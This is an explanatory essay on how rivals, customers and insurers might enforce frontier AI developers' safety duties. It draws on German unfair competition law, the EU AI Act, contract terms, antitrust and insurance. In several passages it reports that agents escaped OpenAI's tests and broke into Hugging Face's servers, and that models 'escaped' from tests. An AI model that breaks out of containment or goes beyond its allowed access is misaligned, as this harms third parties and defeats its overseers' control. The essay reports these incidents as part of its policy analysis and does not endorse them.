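German law makes it easier for rivals to sue. Under section 3a of the Act Against Unfair Competition, a company acts unfairly if it breaks a law meant, at least in part, to regulate market conduct in the interest of market participants. The breach must also be able to noticeably harm consumers, competitors or others in the market. Like the UCL's "unlawful" ground, section 3a enforces duties set by other laws, but it lets a competitor get an injunction without proving that it lost money.

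A dispute between two pharmacists settled how far section 3a can reach into EU law. One sold medicines on Amazon, where customers entered their names, addresses and orders without being asked for explicit consent to the use of this health data, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The other sued under section 3a. The GDPR leaves enforcement mainly to data protection authorities and the people whose data is involved, so the German courts had to ask whether a competitor could enforce it too.

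In *Lindenapotheke*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not prevent member states from letting competitors sue over breaches of it (CJEU press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23*, 2024). The court thought such suits might be particularly effective because they could prevent many breaches. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2025) then held that the GDPR's consent requirement is a market conduct rule and that a competing pharmacist could enforce it.

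Fiorentini (2024), in *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, questions the EU ruling's reasoning. The GDPR describes its remedies as "without prejudice" to others, and the judges inferred from this that national law could add more. She argues that the phrase more naturally refers to other remedies within the GDPR. She also points out that scholars disagree about whether the GDPR protects markets at all or only individuals. The BGH has answered that question for one consent rule. Under the EU AI Act, the same question will have to be argued separately for each duty.

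### Which AI Act duties regulate the market?

The labelling duties in Article 50 of the AI Act are the most likely to qualify. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to an AI, and businesses that publish deepfakes must label them. The law firm Heuking argues in *Who Must Label and What Risks Are at Stake* (2026) that these duties regulate market conduct because they protect consumers from deception and honest businesses from competitors who leave the label off. It adds that breaches are comparatively easy to spot. The Wettbewerbszentrale, a German business association that polices unfair competition, also concludes in its guidance *Kennzeichnung KI-generierter Inhalte* (2026) that rivals can sue if a breach affects fair competition.

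A visible duty can still be unclear. An image counts as a deepfake only if it would falsely appear real, and the Wettbewerbszentrale notes that this could depend on the audience, such as readers of a health magazine or members of a gaming community.

The deepfake duty falls on whoever uses the AI, such as an advertising agency. Frontier developers have a separate duty to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and will apply to existing ones from 2 December, according to pressemitteilung.ws' *KI-Verordnung* (2026). A rival could generate an image and check it for the mark in a few minutes.

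Two other duties on developers might qualify. Providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of their training data. Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* argues that both duties regulate market conduct. According to the Act's preamble, the copyright policy is necessary for a "level playing field" among model providers. This phrasing is close to the wording of section 3a. If German courts agree, one provider could sue another for failing to publish a training data summary.

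A rival's ability to enforce the duties to evaluate and reduce systemic risk is much less certain. One argument for allowing it is that a Cologne court, cited by Wolters Kluwer, enforced a product safety rule through section 3a, and a duty to check a model for catastrophic risks is a kind of product safety rule. But the Act gives the European Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the duties on general-purpose models. A judge could read this as ruling out suits by competitors, or as only keeping national regulators out. The same objection could be raised against suits over the copyright duties, which are in the same chapter. Some systemic-risk duties also have little to do with the market. Protecting a model's weights from theft, for example, happens inside the company whether or not it is selling anything.

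A rival that suspected a developer had skipped an evaluation would in any case have little chance of proving it, because German courts don't order the broad exchange of documents that American discovery allows.

No reported German judgment seems to have tested any of this yet. In July 2026 the Wettbewerbszentrale still expected to wait for the courts, and Article 50 only began to apply in August. The closest ruling of the year came in March under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act. The regional court in Bamberg applied that Act together with section 3a and held that online platforms must keep advertising notices clearly visible throughout influencers' videos (LG Bamberg's *Kennzeichnungspflichten für bezahlte Werbung in Influencer-Videos* (2026)). The ruling is a good sign for suits over AI labels, but it has no bearing on a developer's internal work.

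### Warning letters

A German competitor usually sends a warning letter before going to court. In it, the competitor describes the breach and demands a signed promise to stop, with a contractual penalty for any repeat. It can normally recover its lawyer's fees from the recipient. If the recipient refuses to sign, the competitor can ask a court for an interim injunction. For a missing label, this is about the cheapest form of private enforcement.

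Because the letters are cheap to send, they also attract people who mostly want the fees. One wave targeted websites that used Google Fonts, a free service that can pass visitors' internet addresses to Google. The senders used automated crawlers to find the websites and demanded payment en masse. The Bundesrat, the chamber of Germany's state governments, cites this episode in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Abbau datenschutzrechtlichen Gold-Platings im Wettbewerbsrecht* (2025), a bill to stop competitors from using section 3a to enforce the GDPR. It argues that competitors can use such claims strategically because they have no duty to the public. Unlike an authority, which has to act proportionately, a competitor can pursue even the most trivial breach.

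The federal government opposed the bill because a reform in 2020 had already reduced the financial incentive to send warning letters. Competitors can no longer recover the cost of warning letters about GDPR breaches from businesses with fewer than 250 employees. According to the law firm FGvW's *Data protection and competition law*, they also can't demand a contractual penalty when they first warn a company with fewer than 100 employees. Austria has also acted against mass warning letters, with a rule that took effect on 27 September 2026, according to its chamber of commerce, the WKÖ.

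Frontier developers are too large to benefit from the limits that protect smaller companies. But competitors can't recover the cost of warning letters about online labelling and information duties from a company of any size, and this presumably covers AI labels on the internet. A rival would therefore send a letter only if it wanted the label itself rather than a fee. Proposition 65, where a few dozen enforcers send thousands of notices, might have worked quite differently under such a rule.

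### Why rivals may hold back

Despite these routes, no frontier developer appears to have sued another for breaking a safety duty, though developers evidently will sue to protect their own secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, but a judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI then asked for $1 million in legal fees, days after Apple had also sued it over trade secrets (Stanciuc, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, 2026).

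Safety is different because a developer that wins a suit may have to meet the same standard itself. When California sued over the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI answered that every major laboratory has identified the same problem. If that is true, a rival that persuaded a court to punish OpenAI for losing control of its agents would create a precedent against itself. For example, it might gain $20 million in sales but then spend $100 million making its own tests comply.

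The defendant can also use American discovery to demand the plaintiff's records, so a company that sues over false claims about testing should expect questions about its own claims and could face a countersuit. The same few developers would also face one another repeatedly, so they may all be better off not suing.

Some rival developers depend on each other. Google sells Anthropic much of its computing capacity and owns part of the company, though the two compete for the same customers. Google would gain little by suing a business in which it has invested billions, and Anthropic would have reason to hesitate before suing a supplier it can't easily replace.

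### *Musk v. OpenAI*

These obstacles don't deter every rival, and the most persistent litigant, Elon Musk, illustrates what can go wrong. Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left in 2018. He started xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year, alleging that its leaders had "stole[n] a charity" by moving to a structure with a for-profit arm. He sued over his donations, so the case doesn't test the Lanham Act, but it does show a competitor's owner trying to enforce a promise that OpenAI had made for the public's benefit.

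Musk wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, remove Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public at the time. If Musk had won, his own AI company, xAI, would have gained enormously, whatever happened to the nonprofit.

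In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had three years to claim a breach of charitable trust and two to claim unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Musk said he had understood what OpenAI was doing only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known as early as 2021. The judge adopted the jury's advisory verdict. The jury answered questions only about the time limits, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026)). Musk announced an appeal.

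A rival that watches its competitors closely will tend to learn of a breach early, and it then can't wait to sue until the timing suits it. This usefully limits strategic suits, but it could also defeat a plaintiff that noticed some warning signs years before it could prove anything.

OpenAI's lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". OpenAI (2025) had already countersued, accusing Musk of a campaign of press attacks, harassing legal claims and a sham bid for its assets. In August 2025, a judge ruled that Musk had to face these claims (BNN Bloomberg, *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court*, 2025), but didn't decide whether they were true.

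The trial embarrassed both sides, which other companies will have noticed. Lawyers submitted hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and notes, including Brockman's diaries and messages in which Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed possibly trying to buy OpenAI together. The trial probably benefited the public, because it revealed a lot about how a leading laboratory had made its decisions, even though the suit failed on timing.

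A rival's selfish motive doesn't make its claim wrong, and false advertising law depends on businesses that sue to win back customers. In deciding how wary to be of a suit, a judge should consider the remedy more than the motive. A rival that asks only for the correction of a statement about testing gains little unless the statement was false and won customers. But when a rival asks the court to halt a competitor's next model, the possible delay makes even a weak case worth filing.

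### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

Rivals might watch one another more closely if they had to pay for each other's failures. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. He borrows the idea from the American state associations that make insurers pay policyholders' claims when another insurer fails.

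The proposal responds to the fact that a large enough disaster would leave any single developer judgment-proof, or unable to pay everything it owed. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A company that could pay at most $100 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident does $200 billion or $10 trillion of damage.

Suppose one of five developers does $300 billion of damage but can pay only $100 billion. The other four owe the remaining $200 billion, and the company with the largest share, say 30%, pays $60 billion. If that company thought a competitor's careless testing added a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a disaster each year, the carelessness would cost it an average of $60 million a year, which would pay for a lot of monitoring.

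Friedman hopes developers would respond by negotiating safety agreements, sharing safety tools and auditing one another. They might also set up a joint insurer that charged careless members more. All of this could happen before anyone got hurt, unlike a lawsuit after the event, and regulators wouldn't need to know the right rule in advance.

Making developers pay for each other's harms could create moral hazard, where a company takes less care because others would bear the loss. Friedman's main answer is that the responsible company should lose everything before the others pay. He admits that bankrupting a developer could backfire, for example if it was close to a safety breakthrough, and he considers having the others pay earlier, with loans that the developer would have to repay. He also argues that a developer has more reason to police its peers if it expects them to become reckless.

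The insurance industry's experience gives little reason to expect competitors to police one another effectively. In 1997 the economists Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith found that shareholder-owned insurers took more investment risk after their states created guaranty funds. Effective policing by competitors should have reduced that risk.

Friedman would set each company's share according to its riskiness, which he suggests estimating from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly measure company size, so a large, careful developer would owe more than a small, reckless one and couldn't reduce its bill by testing more thoroughly. A formula that rewarded good testing would need someone to judge the testing, which the proposal was supposed to avoid.

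Shared liability also gives developers no right to inspect each other's laboratories. They would have to agree on inspections, and companies that accuse one another of stealing trade secrets may accept only limited ones. Close cooperation also carries legal risks. AI subscribers have already sued over an alleged coordinated slowdown. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive antitrust law but suggests an explicit exemption.

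As Friedman acknowledges, the scheme also works only if courts regularly hold developers liable. It therefore complements lawsuits rather than replacing them, and it could even make them harder to win. Every developer would want its competitors to be careful before a disaster, but after one, each would save billions if the court found that the company that caused it had done nothing wrong. The people best able to explain to a judge what went wrong would then have a strong reason to stay silent.

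## Can customers enforce safety duties?

Unlike a rival, a customer can get a written promise about safety from a developer. If the developer breaks the promise, the customer can sue for breach of contract without needing a private right of action or proof of lost sales. The strength of the promise depends on the customer's bargaining power. A large bank can negotiate terms, and a government can write conditions into its tenders, but someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot has to accept the developer's standard terms.

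### What a large buyer could ask for

Suppose a bank pays a developer $2 million a year to use its models. Several kinds of contract term could turn the developer's public safety duties into duties it owes to the bank:

- **Warranty of compliance:** the developer promises that it follows its own safety framework.
- **Incident notice:** the developer must tell the bank about safety incidents by a deadline, since its reports to California aren't public.
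- **Audit rights:** the bank, or an expert it hires, may inspect test results and other records.
- **Indemnity:** the developer pays if someone else sues the bank over harm that the model did.
- **Termination:** the bank may leave without paying for the rest of the contract.

A developer with thousands of business customers won't let each of them search its files. Cloud computing companies solved a similar problem by hiring an independent auditor to check their security and letting customers read the report in confidence. Frontier developers could do the same for their safety frameworks.

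A warranty of compliance is weak if the developer can rewrite the framework. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter February 2026* (2026) describes Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as "public but non-binding". Anthropic changed it that month and no longer promises to delay certain potentially dangerous research when it believes it has no significant lead over a competitor. If the bank's contract had referred to the policy "as amended from time to time", the bank would have lost the benefit of that promise without being able to object. It could avoid this by attaching a dated copy to the contract, but the developer would then have to track a different version of the framework for each customer.

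Even a good warranty may be worth little in court, because contract damages normally compensate the customer for what it lost. If the developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, the bank has lost almost nothing. The two sides can avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on the damages for a breach. California courts generally enforce such a term between businesses if the amount was reasonable when they signed the contract. The bank can also threaten to leave, and losing its business would cost the developer $2 million a year.

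### What the standard terms offer

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's published business terms gave customers little basis for enforcing safety duties. OpenAI warranted that its services would materially match their documentation but otherwise supplied them "as is", meaning without further promises about quality. Anthropic also supplied its services "as is". A customer could try to argue that a published safety report counts as documentation, but OpenAI's warranty more naturally covers how the product works.

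Both developers capped their liability at roughly what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. If a model's failure cost the bank $50 million, the bank could usually recover no more than the $2 million it had paid. The developers' indemnities mainly covered claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property. This kind of indemnity wouldn't pay for the damage if the bank's agent broke into another company's servers. Both developers also agreed to notify customers about breaches of their personal data, which is a much narrower duty than reporting a model that escaped from a test.

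Big customers often negotiate their own contracts, which are usually confidential. Some may already contain safety promises, but there is no public count.

### The same promise as a rule and as a standard

A buyer that wants outside testing could ask for an open-ended promise:

*The developer will take reasonable steps to identify and reduce serious risks before releasing a new model, and will use qualified outside experts where appropriate.*

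Or it could ask for a clear rule:

*Before the developer releases a new model to the customer, an evaluator named in Annex B will run the tests in Annex C on that model. The customer will receive the evaluator's signed report by the day of release. Until the report arrives, the customer's fees fall by 10%, and after 30 days the customer may end the contract.*

Under the clear rule, the bank has to prove that it had a contract, that the developer released the model on a certain day and that no report had arrived. It can prove all of this from its own records. The parties could then dispute only whether 10% was a reasonable fee reduction to agree on, which for a fee of $2 million a year is about $17,000 a month.

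Under the open-ended promise, the bank would need to show what a reasonable developer would have done, probably through an expert. It would also need to show what this developer did, mostly from the developer's files. To get damages, it would have to prove that the failure caused it a loss. It might spend more than $1 million on the case and recover nothing.

The clear clause is weak because the developer could comply by delivering a report showing that the model failed every test. The bank would at least know this and could refuse to use the model. A stricter clause could forbid release below a named score, but the bank probably knows even less than a legislature about where to set the score, and no single customer is likely to get a veto over a developer's release schedule. The bank might also prefer a 10% discount to testing.

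### Governments as customers

A government buys on behalf of the public, so it has more reason than a bank to care about harm to strangers. It is also a very large customer and can require bidders to accept a safety term.

The US Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued two memoranda on buying AI in 2025, but neither makes a contract depend on whether the developer follows its own framework for catastrophic risk. M-25-22, issued in April, covers tenders from the autumn of 2025 onwards. Among other things, it tells agencies to stop vendors from training their models on non-public government data without consent, to avoid dependence on one vendor and to keep monitoring each system's performance and risks. M-26-04, issued in December, tells agencies that buy language models to obtain basic documents such as the vendor's acceptable use policy and a summary of the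 model's capabilities and limits.

The December memorandum carried out President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires vendors to meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the contract terms the order prescribes, a vendor that breaks these principles and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time may lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system. The principles are open-ended, but the government could attach the same sanction to a clear safety duty, such as publishing a test report before release, without new legislation. A developer that knowingly lied about its compliance to get paid could also owe the government triple damages under the federal False Claims Act.

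European public buyers can use model clauses for AI contracts, which procurement experts working with the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses include duties for the supplier to manage risk, keep technical records and let the buyer carry out audits. They are voluntary, and were written for complete AI systems rather than the general-purpose models inside them. If a small company sells scheduling software to a hospital and the software runs on an OpenAI model, the company can agree to an audit of its own work but can't commit OpenAI to one.

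A government may also want fewer safeguards than the developer does. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged these measures in court. The government's buying power worked against the developer's restrictions, whether or not the government was right about who should decide how the military uses a tool.

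### What the AI Act makes developers tell their customers

The EU AI Act entitles some customers to information about a model, so they don't have to negotiate for it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the companies that handle a model into those that develop it, train it further for a special purpose, build it into a product, or use the product. Under Article 53 of the Act, the developer must give companies that build its model into their own AI systems enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties.

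The minimum information listed in Annex XII includes the tasks the model is meant for, the developer's acceptable use policy, the model's architecture and number of parameters, the technical means of building it into a product, and the type and origin of the training data. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also promise to answer requests for further necessary information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. A software company that makes such a request can tell from its own email whether the developer met the deadline.

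But the annex doesn't require developers to give these companies their safety test results. A separate annex requires developers of systemic-risk models to describe their evaluations and adversarial testing (attempts to make a model misbehave), but they give that description to the regulator, on request. Serious incident reports also go to officials. A company that builds a product on the model may therefore be told its parameter count without being told that the model recently escaped from a test.

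Teichmann argues that the Act's information duties work through contracts, because written instructions and limits pass from one company to the next along the supply chain. The customer takes on most of the promises about use. For example, a hospital that uses a high-risk system has to follow the supplier's instructions and suspend the system if it presents a risk. Suspensions could put some pressure on developers by reducing their revenue. However, the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

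If a developer withholds the information in Annex XII, the company that needs it can complain to the Commission's AI Office. The company can also use the annex as a checklist in contract negotiations, adding test results and incident notices to what the law requires.

### Individual subscribers

A subscriber does not negotiate the contract, so the obvious claim is deception. That claim succeeds only if the developer made a misleading statement, as with a rival's false advertising claim, and the subscriber lost money because of it.

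California's Supreme Court took a fairly broad view of what counts as lost money in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011). Kwikset sold locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the court held that buyers had lost money if they had relied on the label and wouldn't otherwise have bought the locks. A chatbot subscriber could make the same argument if they paid $20 because the maker falsely claimed that an outside laboratory had tested the product.

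But few subscribers have read a safety framework, so most would struggle to show that they relied on one. The same court had partly solved this problem in a 2009 case about tobacco advertising. It held that in a class action under the Unfair Competition Law, only the named plaintiffs have to show that they personally relied on the deception. One subscriber who read and relied on a framework could therefore represent millions who never read it, provided that they saw the same kind of statement. The usual remedy would be a refund, perhaps only of the part of the price that buyers paid for the supposed testing.

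Many terms of service require customers to give up the right to join a class action and to resolve disputes through arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 included both requirements, although new users could opt out within 30 days. The terms also limited the company's liability to $100 or the past twelve months' fees, whichever was greater.

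The US Supreme Court enforces class-action waivers even when they make a claim not worth bringing. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple wanted to bring a class action over $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free, and the Court held that California could not refuse to enforce the waiver. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Court enforced a waiver against merchants whose antitrust case needed expert evidence costing at least several hundred thousand dollars, although the most a single merchant could recover was $38,549.

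Developers' business partners have also tried to use these clauses. In an antitrust suit by ChatGPT subscribers over Microsoft's cloud computing deal with OpenAI, Microsoft accused the plaintiffs of trying to avoid the arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms (Riley, 2025). The subscribers had agreed to those terms with OpenAI, not with Microsoft. At a hearing in April 2026, the judge questioned Microsoft's argument for arbitration but didn't indicate how he would rule (Miller, 2026).

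Arbitration clauses can also be expensive for the company. In 2020 a judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate individually with more than 5,000 couriers, which meant about $9.5 million in arbitration fees before any claim was decided. OpenAI's terms reduced this risk by grouping similar claims into batches.

The California Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a contract can't take away a customer's right to seek an order protecting the general public. A subscriber who had lost $20 because of a false safety claim could therefore still seek an order stopping the developer from making that claim. But the developer could comply by deleting the claim, without doing any testing.

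### Do customers want what the duties protect?

Most victims of the catastrophes that the state frontier laws are meant to prevent would not be the developer's customers in any useful sense. Customers would benefit from an early release, while strangers would bear most of the risk.

Suppose a new model would save a bank $200,000 a month, and outside testing would delay the model by six weeks. The delay would cost the bank about $300,000. If the testing would mainly prevent an attack on somebody else's water supply, the bank has no financial reason to insist on the testing, and a competing bank that didn't insist would get the savings first.

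The bank does care about risks to itself. An agent it was using could delete its records or attack someone else. The bank could be liable for such an attack, and California law wouldn't let it blame the agent. It therefore has a reason to ask about testing and demand a wider indemnity, and its insurer may require it to do both.

Customers' self-interest extends less easily to what happens inside the developer. A warranty to customers that the finished product was secure wouldn't have covered the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests, but a warranty that OpenAI followed its framework might have, if the framework made a specific promise about such tests.

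A public university or a charity might accept worse terms in exchange for a promise that protects others. It could also let someone else enforce that promise, for example by naming a watchdog group in the contract and giving it the right to demand the test report. California law allows an outsider to enforce a contract if benefiting that outsider was a motivating purpose of the parties and the claim is consistent with what they expected. The developer would have to agree, and it might reasonably object to giving another party the right to sue it.

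Customers could also increase their bargaining power by negotiating together, but a joint refusal to buy can provoke an antitrust suit. Elon Musk's social network X sued a group of advertisers over an alleged boycott. A judge dismissed the case in March 2026 because X had not shown that an antitrust violation had harmed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). That ruling is somewhat reassuring for a group of hospitals that want the same safety clause, although a judge could rule differently if the group provided most of a developer's revenue.

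### The subscribers' suit over a slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok. They allege that the developers unlawfully agreed to slow down, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

The complaint centres on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate in slowing AI progress for the sake of safety. Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly expressed agreement the same day. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026), the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement asking the government to support a global effort to slow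 automated AI development.

The plaintiffs argue that subscribers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than they would under competition. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *What is antitrust, and why are Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google being* compares this to four carmakers. Each is allowed to decide to add a safety feature before launching its next model, but they aren't allowed to agree not to build faster cars for several years.

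The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements between these companies control its safety, so the suit isn't simply a demand for faster chatbots. Four plaintiffs are also poor evidence of what millions of subscribers want. But if they win an order against any joint slowdown, the immediate effect would be to remove a restraint on the speed of AI development.

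The defendants did not immediately comment on the suit. Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay, where he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. In court, the companies could argue that agreeing with an essay isn't the same as agreeing to restrict output. Rivals can legally do the same thing if each decides independently, and they can lobby the government together. But competing executives rarely announce their agreement publicly on the same day, so the plaintiffs have more evidence than similar behaviour alone.

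The subscribers would also have to show that the alleged agreement made their subscriptions worse. Microsoft called the injury in the ChatGPT cloud case indirect and speculative, and someone complaining about a model that was never released faces a similar difficulty. Damages could still be large because antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. If ten million subscribers had each lost $2 a month for a year, the developers would owe $720 million. Each subscriber's share would be only $72, which is why the dispute over arbitration is important.

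SpaceXAI tried to invoke arbitration and separate itself from the case. The plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had denied SpaceXAI's bid to separate, according to Mathur-Ashton, but that ruling didn't decide whether the companies had made an unlawful agreement.

### How far developers may agree on safety

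Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal "per se", meaning courts condemn them without hearing the justification. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output.

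Most safety cooperation between AI developers is probably lawful under antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks testing one another's models and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious problems, though companies that also exchanged release dates or pricing plans would take a bigger risk. An agreement to pause is much riskier legally, because a developer that stops training or releasing models restricts its output. Felstead applies antitrust law to four ways of pausing that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 for models that fail tests for dangerous capabilities.

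| Form of pause | How it would work | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when one of their models fails | Considerable, with a risk of per se illegality |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer contracts with the same auditor and pauses when told that any developer's model has failed | Real, but objective tests and an independent auditor might help to justify rule of reason treatment |
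| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None for complying with it |

Developers can't count on safety as a defence to an antitrust claim. An engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument because antitrust law doesn't allow a defence that competition itself is unreasonable. The subscribers likewise argue in their complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI*).

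Congress has loosened antitrust law for joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees rule of reason treatment for research joint ventures, and it limits damages to the actual loss, rather than triple the loss, for companies that notify the government in advance. But it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that have a narrow safety trigger, have a time limit and are open to review. He acknowledges that gridlock in Congress is an obstacle, and Senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would exempt companies this powerful.

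Competition is another reason for caution. The French developer Mistral accused some established companies of using the moment to consolidate their position. If a pause began while the four leading companies were ahead and ended when they chose, it could protect them from smaller rivals, whatever its effect on safety.

Customers can avoid part of this problem because a contract between a developer and a buyer isn't an agreement between competitors. If a government required the same outside tests from every developer that wanted its business, each developer could accept or refuse independently. The result might be close to what the developers would have agreed among themselves, at least for the models they sell to that government. The buyer would have to avoid passing assurances from one developer to another, because courts can treat a customer that organises a deal among its suppliers as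 part of the conspiracy.

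## Can insurers enforce safety duties?

A developer's liability insurer promises to pay whatever the developer owes to people it harms, so the insurer has a financial interest in preventing harm to anyone. A customer, by contrast, has little reason to pay for testing that mainly protects strangers.

Insurance can also make a developer take less care, the same moral hazard that Friedman's plan for shared liability must overcome. Insurers are useful as enforcers only if their efforts to prevent losses outweigh this moral hazard.

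### From the application form to the claim

Before an insurer agrees to cover a developer, it can ask how the developer isolates its tests from the internet, who may switch off a model's safeguards and whether a model has ever escaped. It can then set the premium based on the answers. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers to inspect each plant and adjusts the premium based on what they find (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). An insurer can also make the developer pay the first $20 million of any loss, so that the developer still has a financial reason to prevent accidents.

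The insurer can then write conditions into the policy, such as an outside check of every test environment, and send inspectors to see whether the developer meets them. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than others, and became 30% safer once the monitoring started.

An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover. An insurer that disliked tests with the safeguards switched off could exclude any harm those tests caused, and the developer would have to run them at its own risk.

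An insurer may also refuse to pay if the developer gave a false answer on the application form. California law lets an insurer cancel a policy retroactively if the applicant misstated or concealed a fact that mattered to its decision to offer cover. The insurer doesn't have to show that the false answer caused the accident, and even an honest mistake can be enough.

However, the power to refuse payment might discourage honesty inside the company. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny cover to a company's directors because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally (Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). He thought this could add force to a voluntary agreement between AI companies. But directors who took the threat seriously might prefer staff not to put safety problems in writing.

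An insurer that has paid a victim's losses can usually take over the victim's right to sue whoever caused them, which lawyers call subrogation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. If Hugging Face had a policy that covered the break-in and claimed on it, its insurer could sue OpenAI to recover what it paid without worrying about the relationship between the two companies.

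The insurer gets only the rights its customer had, though. If a bank's contract with a developer caps the developer's liability, the same cap would usually apply to the bank's insurer.

### Conditions an insurer can check

Suppose a developer wants $300 million of cover. The insurer believes the developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a loss that uses up the whole policy, or 1% if an outsider checks its test environments. The insurer's average yearly payout would be $6 million without the check and $3 million with it, so it could offer a discount of up to $3 million to a developer that has the check.

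If the policy only requires "appropriate containment", the insurer can't tell which kind of developer it is dealing with. It might assume both kinds are equally likely and charge everyone $4.5 million plus its expenses. The careful developer would then pay $1.5 million too much and get no discount for the check.

Instead of a vague safety condition, the insurer could require a signed report from a named engineering firm before any test with the safeguards off, and a new report after any escape before testing resumes. In July 2026, OpenAI resumed testing two days after taking the compromised software offline. Under this requirement, it would have needed a new report first, and the insurer could have proved a breach from a few dates. To prove a breach of the vague condition, the insurer would need experts, and American courts usually interpret ambiguous policy wording in the policyholder's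 favour.

Unlike most private plaintiffs, insurers can also enforce reporting deadlines without having lost any money. An insurer can require the developer to send it a copy of every incident report by the legal deadline, and refuse to renew the policy if the copies arrive late. The insurer doesn't need a private right of action to do this, and it would see reports that California keeps from the public.

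An insurer will enforce a duty only if a breach makes a payout more likely. State penalties mostly don't lead to payouts, since California prohibits insurance for penalties that its attorney general wins under the Unfair Competition Law, and courts would probably treat fines under SB 53 similarly. An insurer would therefore have a strong interest in containment but much less in a missing transparency report, unless its absence suggested that the developer had skipped testing.

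### When does insurance reduce harm?

Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, so he has a professional interest in the answer, but his article describes many failures. He says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when insurers' work to prevent losses does more good than moral hazard does harm.

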